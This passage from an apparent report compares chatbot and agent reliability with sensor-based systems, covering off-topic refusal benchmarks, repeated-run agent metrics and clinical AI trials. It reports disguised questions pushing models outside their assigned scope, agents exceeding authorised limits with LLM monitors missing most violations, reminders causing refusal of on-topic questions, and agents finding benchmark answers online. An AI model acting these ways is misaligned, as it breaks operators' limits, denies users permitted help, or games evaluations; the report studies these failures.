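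The 12 models in the main comparison failed to refuse, on average, 30% of plain off-topic questions in English and 74% of reworded ones. The headline failure rates are lower, at 12.24% and 70.72%. The 12.24% figure is too favourable, because it matches the English average for just three large models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B).

The researchers also tested six closed models in English, and the best of them did far better. The table includes four of the six.

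| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.93 |

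So the leading models of 2025 could keep to a topic, but high scores don't guarantee that a model will. The researchers used a further disguise to get both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the agent's job.

One mistake could also lead to more. Acting as a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B at first refused 69% of reworded questions and nearly all plain ones. After answering one reworded question, it refused only 3% of further reworded questions and 53% of plain ones. A chatbot's earlier mistake becomes part of the text it continues from, while a vehicle's monitor can gain evidence with each frame.

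### Reminding the model of its job

The researchers tried adding two instructions to the end of the user's message. The first, to "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before responding, raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 41 points, to 94.99, and Qwen-3 30B's by 27. The second, to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond, removes some of the disguise. It raised the same models' scores by 23 and 18 points. GPT-5 had less room to improve and gained about 3 points from either instruction.

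These reminders can also make an agent refuse on-topic questions. With the first reminder, Gemma-3 27B refused far more reworded questions, but its acceptance rate for on-topic questions fell from 74% to 37%, and its score dropped by 13 points. In Chinese, Mistral 24B's acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30%. A developer therefore has to test a reminder on each model and in each language.

### Forbidden requests within the right topic

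A bank's chatbot can usually recognise an astronomy question as off-topic. A forbidden request for investment advice is harder to recognise, because it concerns the bank's own business. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind in eight simulated organisations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 99.9% of the plain questions in *OffTopicEval*, refused only 27% of the plainly forbidden requests in *Compass*. Average refusal rates for the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 13% to 40%, and from 3% to 20% when the request was disguised. Part of the gap between the two tests comes from stricter scoring in *Compass*, which credited only explicit refusals, so a reply that politely avoided the forbidden part could count as a failure.

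In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored this more finely by listing what each reply should include and avoid. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a food company's chatbot which lunch to choose. The chatbot may describe the products but mustn't give personal medical advice, so a good reply answers only part of the question. Five recent models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of replies when a single rule applied. When several rules applied at once, error rates across nine models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

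Those higher rates don't estimate everyday performance, because Liu and colleagues wrote the questions to expose failures. In a comparison using two models, their method produced a 32% error rate, against 4% to 11% for simpler ways of writing questions about the same companies. But requests involving several rules made up 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, and errors were about three times as frequent in them as in other cases. Liu and colleagues also put 90 such questions to public chatbots in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, which got 44 wrong.

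Agents that use tools have similar trouble with subtle boundaries. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents packaged instructions for particular jobs and included 53 tasks that those instructions didn't suit. All the models avoided the instructions when there was a clear cue, such as the name of a different software framework. But on some tasks whose topic merely overlapped with that of the instructions, all the models used them unnecessarily.

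*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep to their authorised limits under pressure to reach a goal. Eight models stayed within them in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the most capable ones varied widely. When a language model reviewed the runs, it flagged only 9% to 49% of the runs in which software had verified a violation. This is another reason to let ordinary code enforce a limit wherever it can.

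### Separate topic classifiers

Developers can also use a separate classifier to make the decision. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained small models to compare a user's message with the system prompt and output a probability that the message is off-topic. The developer then chooses a threshold, as with images. Their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.99 on 17,201 messages written by a language model.

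Real messages have proved harder to classify. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested classifiers on 200 real queries to a JPMorgan Chase cash-management chatbot, of which 46 were off-topic. Its specially trained classifier was 76% accurate, and GPT-5.2 was 72% accurate. Labelling every query "on-topic" would have been 77% accurate, and an untrained small model apparently did this.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for rare departures on the road. Lakara and colleagues also report a score that gives equal weight to on-topic and off-topic queries. Together, the two scores imply that their classifier caught about 21 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 23 of the 154 legitimate ones, while GPT-5.2 caught about 2. The trained classifier was much more useful, but it missed more than half of the off-topic queries. This small test at one bank suggests that results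 on generated messages can be far too optimistic, though it can't show how such filters perform in general.

### Whether the two sets of results are comparable

These experiments can't show which kind of system is better at recognising the edge of its domain. An astronomy question is probably familiar to a language model, which has probably seen plenty of astronomy in training. The question is out of bounds only because the system prompt excludes it. A detector of unfamiliar text might accept it, just as a detector of unfamiliar images might accept a clear, ordinary street one block outside a shuttle's permitted route.

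*OffTopicEval* also deliberately disguised its reworded questions, whereas fog is not disguised as clear weather. A fairer comparison would use images altered to fool the detector, but none of the image and lidar tests described here did that.

The results from the two fields can be compared by counting a language model's refusals as alarms. On this measure, Qwen-3 235B had a false-alarm rate of about 1% and detected 99% of plain off-topic questions, but only 29% of disguised ones. The brain-scan check did about as well on obvious outsiders, and image detectors also did badly when the outsiders resembled normal images. In both fields, a detection rate as high as 99% may therefore be due more to an easy test than to a good system.

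Off-topic messages may be common enough to make a chatbot filter's alarms more reliable than the car's. If 23% of messages were off-topic, as in Lakara and colleagues' test, a filter that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be right in about 85% of its alarms, compared with 1 in 530 for the car. A false alarm usually does less harm as well, since a customer can rephrase a question more easily than a car can stop in traffic. But rephrasing also gives a person who wants a forbidden answer more chances to get past the filter. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64%.

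## Repeated-run tests of language model agents

A language model agent can handle a request correctly once and fail the next time, even if the wording is the same and nobody is trying to trick it. Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, one different token early on can lead the agent to call a different tool. Running a benchmark once can't show how often this happens, so some researchers run each task several times.

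### Success over repeated runs

If an agent has probability $p$ of completing a task and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of $k$ runs is $p^k$. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass^k. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^k$. For a task with $p = 0.6$, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs is 1.7%, while the chance of succeeding at least once is 99.9%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can choose the best of eight attempts, but pass^k is better for an airline, where eight customers with the same request get one attempt each.

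An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k, the chance that it solves a task in all k trials. An agent that solves the same six tasks out of ten every time has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 1.7%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports that on τ-bench, agents with a 60% success rate may have only a 25% success rate across repeated trials. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that failures are easier to manage when they occur on a fixed set of tasks. An airline could send those tasks to its staff, but it can't do that if different tasks fail each time.

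### Twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest came out in April and May 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. The researchers ran each task five times. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats, and asked them to rate their confidence after finishing. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

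| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same cost |
| Robustness | Resistance to tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, severity of violations |

For outcome consistency, each task gets a score that depends on $r$, the share of runs in which the agent solves it:

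$$\text{task score} = (2r - 1)^2$$

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of its task scores. A task it solves in 90% of runs scores $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, and its chance of solving that task eight times in a row is about 43%. A task it solves in half of the runs scores 0, and a task it always solves or always fails scores 1. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that this old model succeeded 20.5% of the time but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore include the success rate.

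The first version of the study contained an error in this formula, which gave a score of zero to every task without five identical outcomes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75% from that version in *New Paper*. The agents' corrected averages across two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87 on the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected metric gives scores that are slightly too high when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance will often get four or five matching outcomes, so its average score is 0.2 when it should be 0.

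For reworded instructions, the metric compares accuracy after rewording with accuracy on the original wording:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.85. One that solves 20% of tasks with either wording scores 1, so a weak agent can be very robust by this measure. The reworded instructions imitated how people type, with abbreviations, missing words and small errors.

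The Brier score measures predictability by comparing the agent's confidence $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each task costs the agent the square of the difference, and the average cost comes off a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2$$

An agent that gives 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. An agent that always answered "50%" would score 0.75. Only six of the 15 agents had a better average score across the two benchmarks.

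The safety score combines the chance of breaking a rule with the average severity of the violations, which runs from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a serious one:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a violation rate of 6.4% for the model and implies an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of $1 - 0.064 \times 0.6 \approx 0.96$.

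### A narrow benchmark and an open-ended one

The study's two benchmarks partly test whether narrower tasks make agents more reliable. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy, using a small set of tools. GAIA consists of questions that may require web searches, reading files, writing code and several steps of reasoning. Neither benchmark involves sensing the physical world in real time.

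The table shows averages over the 15 agents. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench figures are derived from the GAIA figures and the dashboard's combined averages for both tests.

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 63% |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Consistency of cost | 0.67 | 0.82 |
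| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Telling successes from failures (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | Nearly 100% | 84% |

Agents were 16 points more accurate on τ-bench, the narrow benchmark, than on GAIA, but their overall reliability was almost the same, and they were no more likely to get the same outcome each time. Rewording tasks hurt performance less on τ-bench. The researchers think this is because an airline request can lead to only a few valid tool calls, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run a completely different web search. Lower sensitivity to wording therefore seems a plausible benefit of a bounded domain.

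On τ-bench, however, the agents' confidence was little better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, as measured by AUROC, so it would be a poor trigger for transferring a customer to staff. Rule violations are harder to compare because the benchmarks had different rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which don't apply to GAIA because its agents don't charge customers.

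The models behind these averages differ widely. GPT-5.5 has an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is less reliable on τ-bench (0.72) than on GAIA (0.74), according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, although it is more accurate on τ-bench. Newer models are slightly more reliable than older ones on τ-bench and hardly more reliable on GAIA.

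Progress also differs between metrics. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-5.5. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, while AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

The benchmarks differ in several ways besides scope. The researchers used 165 GAIA questions but 26 τ-bench airline tasks, and each benchmark had its own software connecting the model to its tools. On τ-bench, an agent can learn of a mistake from the simulated customer's replies. GAIA's questions may also be harder. GAIA is less open than real chatbot use, since every question has one short correct answer.

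The researchers had to correct both tests. They dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because of errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench mentions answer keys that required cancelling flights when the policy prohibited it. An agent that confidently followed the policy would be marked wrong under such a key and so appear overconfident. On GAIA, agents had sometimes found the answers in online copies of the benchmark, so the researchers blocked those sites. A cleaner test of bounding would give the same model the same airline tasks twice, once with only the airline's tools and once with a web browser and a code interpreter as well.

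### Is the overall score arbitrary?

The overall reliability score is a plain average of three groups:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\right)$$

Other weights would be just as defensible, and they would change the ranking. The agent on the dashboard with the highest robustness score has an accuracy of only 50.3%. Consistency is itself an average of outcome, actions and cost, so getting the same result every time counts for one ninth of the total. An agent also loses points if it reaches the right answer through different actions on different runs, which matters to an auditor but probably not to most customers.

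Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are partly subjective. They took the four groups from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments so the results couldn't influence it. That is a good precaution, but it doesn't justify equal weights. The researchers advise deployers to look at the individual metrics and choose weights for their own use.

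The main finding, that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, calls for some caution for the same reason. Average robustness, which makes up a third of the score, is already about 0.93 and has little room to rise. The slow progress in outcome consistency is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the score is weighted.

Safety is left out of the average because rare, severe failures matter most. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score 0.99 on safety, and including that score would raise its average. Adding safety to GPT-5.5's τ-bench score would raise it from about 0.89 to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of cases. Leaving safety out is sensible, but the separate safety score is also an average and can hide the same catastrophe. The test is also too small to find rare events. With 26 tasks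 and five runs each, an agent that caused serious harm in 2.3% of runs would have about a one in 20 chance of causing none in the test, even if all 130 runs were independent.

Another objection is that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree in principle, but put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent handling 10,000 requests a day would fail 100 times a day at 99% accuracy and once every ten days at 99.999%. The researchers doubt that language model agents are on course to reach that threshold. They concede that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

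The results may also overstate how consistent the agents are in ordinary deployments, which often choose tokens at random. The researchers turned off this randomness where a model allowed it, and the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

### What reliability engineers ask for

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that they don't measure this probability. For a general agent, people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list the requests it will receive, and the websites and tools it uses keep changing.

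In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. A bounded deployment makes all three easier to provide. An airline, for example, can specify its agent's job, count the kinds of request the agent receives and control which tools it uses. Bounding a deployment may therefore make an agent's reliability measurable even where it doesn't make the agent more reliable.

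Pan and colleagues also define failure differently from the benchmarks. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person, whereas GAIA gives credit only for the right answer. Under their rule, an agent that passed every question to a person would look perfect, so a test would also have to report how many requests the agent completed. They count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, which is harder to apply because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

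They recommend reporting success across all $k$ runs and retesting whatever a change of model, prompt or tool might affect. They also recommend dividing failures by a measure of use, such as miles for a car and task-hours or tool calls for an agent.

### An equivalent test for a car or a scanner

The most literal equivalent of a repeated-run test for a driverless car would be to play the same recorded drive through its perception software five times. This wouldn't reveal much, because perception software usually doesn't involve random sampling and would probably give almost the same result each time, including the same mistakes.

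A more useful test would repeat the same situation. A pedestrian dummy could step out from behind a parked van 50 times, on a track or in a simulator, with small changes in light, clothing and walking speed. Testers would record how often the car avoided the dummy and, after repeating this for other situations, count those in which the car succeeded every time. For medical imaging, they could scan the same patient twice, repositioning the patient in between, and check whether the software reached the same correct conclusion both times.

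Most of the other metrics also apply to sensor-grounded systems. Testers could disconnect a camera instead of disabling a software tool, or switch to another manufacturer's scanner instead of changing the data format. They could measure severity by the speed of an impact or the seriousness of a missed disease. Rewording a request has no close equivalent. Repeated physical tests always differ slightly, so they test consistency and robustness together. A fair comparison would therefore also vary the language model agent's requests and data in every run.

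Five runs per situation would be far too few to test a good driving system. If a car hits the dummy once in 100,000 encounters, five runs in each of 200 situations would show no collision 99% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. GPT-5.5 fails about one τ-bench run in five, so even a small test reveals its failures.

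To turn such results into a rate of failure on the road, testers would also need to know how often each situation occurs. If situation $s$ occurs $f_s$ times per mile and the car fails in a share $q_s$ of cases, then

$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_s f_s q_s$$

An encounter that happens every 50 miles and goes wrong once in 100,000 times adds one failure per 5 million miles. An airline could use its chatbot's logs to make the same calculation per customer request. For that, the developer of a general chatbot would need failure rates for almost everything people ask.

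## Clinical trials of image-reading devices and chatbots

A car's collisions are hard to compare with a chatbot's wrong answers. The comparison is easier in medicine, because researchers can test software that reads scans and software that produces text in much the same way, against either experts' judgements or ordinary care. The trials so far suggest that who operates the software matters at least as much as whether it has a sensor.

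### Intended use as an operating domain

The maker of a medical device must state its intended use, including the patients, equipment and output. This statement is medicine's closest equivalent to an ODD. One example is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The main conditions below come from Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*.

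| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Aged 22 or over, with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Clinic staff |
| Exclusions | Visual symptoms, pregnancy, past retinal surgery and others | Clinic staff |
| Camera | One model, the Topcon NW400 | Clinic staff |
| Photographs | In focus and showing the right parts of the retina | Software |

The software receives only four photographs, so it can't tell whether the patient is pregnant or has blurred vision. The staff have to enforce many of the limits on its use themselves, as the driver of a car with level 2 automation does.

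The output is also narrow. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. If it can't produce a result, the staff must repeat the test or refer the patient. That referral works like a minimal risk condition. Digital Diagnostics warns that a patient whose eyes remain unreadable after pupil-widening drops may have sight-threatening disease.

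A device's intended use depends more on its authorisation than on its software. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes the device's use on hospital inpatients in Germany, where it sorts patients into four grades of disease. EyeArt, a competing device, is intended for a similar patient group, but the FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt lists three cameras.

### The IDx-DR trial

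*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, which experts graded without seeing the software's results. Every patient had both tests, so there was no control group. The device's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and held the results until the end.

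The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) was 87.2% and specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared) was 90.7%.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The device still compares well with eye specialists. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies used the same grading scale but different patients.

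The headline figures leave out patients whose photographs the software couldn't grade. Of the 852 patients the experts had graded, 33 were left out for this reason, and ten of the 33 had the disease. How safe it is for the software to give no result depends on the clinic's follow-up. If a missing result counts as a missed case, sensitivity falls to 173/208, or 83%. If the clinic refers all 33 patients as instructed, sensitivity rises to 183/208, or 88%, but 23 of the referrals are unnecessary.

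The software also had a lot of help producing an answer. It checked the pictures within seconds and prompted staff to retake poor ones, and nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils. The picture check is an advantage over the vision-language models that described images nobody had attached.

Software built for a narrow task can also miss signs of other diseases. The software did not flag six of the eleven patients who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It isn't designed to look for glaucoma, but an eye specialist might have noticed the enlargement.

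### Accuracy in a new setting

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Some of the drop probably came from photographs taken by newly trained staff and from a less selected group of patients. The trial also set a stricter test. The experts in the laboratory study graded the same flat photographs as the software, whereas those in the trial had stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that the software could not detect.

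A device's measured accuracy can depend as much on the grading standard as on the clinic. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which the device's sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the standard. A hospital that measures a drop in accuracy after installing such a device has to work out whether the device is performing worse or the grading standard has changed.

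A device's positive results can also become less reliable at a new site, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive results that are false, as with alarms for rare departures from a car's domain. Roughly three in four positive results are correct at the trial's prevalence of about 24%, but only about one in three would be correct at a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease. Unnecessary referrals to a specialist are a fairly mild harm, but they could overwhelm a small eye department.

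Makers of newer devices still run this kind of trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a system called AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients in all. Trials like these measure how well a device agrees with experts, but they don't show how many people keep their sight because a clinic uses it.

### A randomised trial of mammography

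The MASAI trial in Sweden came closer to measuring patients' outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. A radiologist read each mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10.

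The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
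| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's 12% comes from the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates, which is 0.88. The headline overstates the certainty of this result, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which is consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin.

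The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published figures imply roughly 338 cancers detected with AI and 262 without, and 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so might have caused harm after the two years, in which case finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused any. The trial was not designed to tell these apart.

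The saving in labour is clearer. The ASCO Post reports that AI support cut radiologists' workload by 44%. Similar safety with much less reading may be reason enough for a screening programme short of radiologists to adopt the software.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of LLM use much closer to open deployment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient, say what they would do and name the conditions they had considered.

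Three groups each had a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation | Right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
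| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone. Every group of chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

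Some of the accuracy was lost because, as the table shows, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. This was probably because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more symptoms. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking the correct ones.

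The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 95% and 34% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. Participants were also acting out a script, so if asked about a stiff neck they could only look back at the text, whereas someone with a real headache could check for one. All three models are now old. Newer ones may generate better questions, though Bean and colleagues point out that higher scores on medical tests wouldn't prove it. They also replaced the human participants with simulated patients generated by a language model. The simulated patients' answers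 included a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

### A language model inside a clinic's workflow

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model in a much more restricted way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the record to GPT-4o at fixed points, such as when the officer finishes typing the diagnosis. The model's reply appears as a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer makes every decision. The tool covers most of primary care, but it is used only to look for mistakes.

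*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave an AI decision-support tool to about half of its clinical officers, and the tool ran invisibly for the others. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of 5,666 records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

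The software alone did not achieve this. In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by amounts small enough to be due to chance, and officers left red warnings unresolved about as often as they would have without seeing them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed officers how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

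The results call for caution because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and because the raters saw only the written record. A tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was, and the largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in recording the patient's history and examination. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

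*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

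After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the raw failure rate was higher with it. The reversal may be because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other. The adjusted result was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

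The notes improved again, as did the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. This trial probably doesn't contradict the first one. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks even if the doctor makes a mistake, so a real fall in errors might hardly change the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

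Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4%. Keeping a person in charge is meant to filter out bad advice, but the officers seem to have filtered out a lot of good advice as well. No serious harm was traced to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

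### A cleared device with a language model

Regulators have started to authorise devices that contain language models, at least in very limited roles. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it calls the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models. The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe, another law firm, identifies it as an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the announcement could refer to a newer version.

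A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. The language model handles the conversation, and ordinary code calculates the dose. The hospital appointment assistant divided the work in a similar way, with booking software checking every cancellation. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, later updates have to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same readings always give the same dose.

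As Innolitics points out, the greater risk is then that the model passes on the wrong facts. If a patient says their blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150, the code may correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The app can also take readings directly from a glucose meter, which makes it safer by removing that mistake.

The clearance is weak evidence about how well the app works. The FDA accepted the app as equivalent to an older insulin calculator based on software documentation and usability tests, without a clinical study of the app itself. The clearance summary doesn't mention a language model. IDx-DR, which had no such predecessor, went through a 900-patient trial.

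The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026. According to Covington's (2026) summary, risk rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous, and as the consequences of a wrong output become more serious. By November there were hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which does not permit a device to be sold, went in March to a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Hall (2026) in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*.

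### Sensing, narrow use or the operator

The systems differ in who supplies the input and who acts on the output, as well as in whether they use a sensor.

| System | Works from | Who supplies the input | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Retinal photographs | Trained clinic staff | Clinic staff, by a fixed rule |
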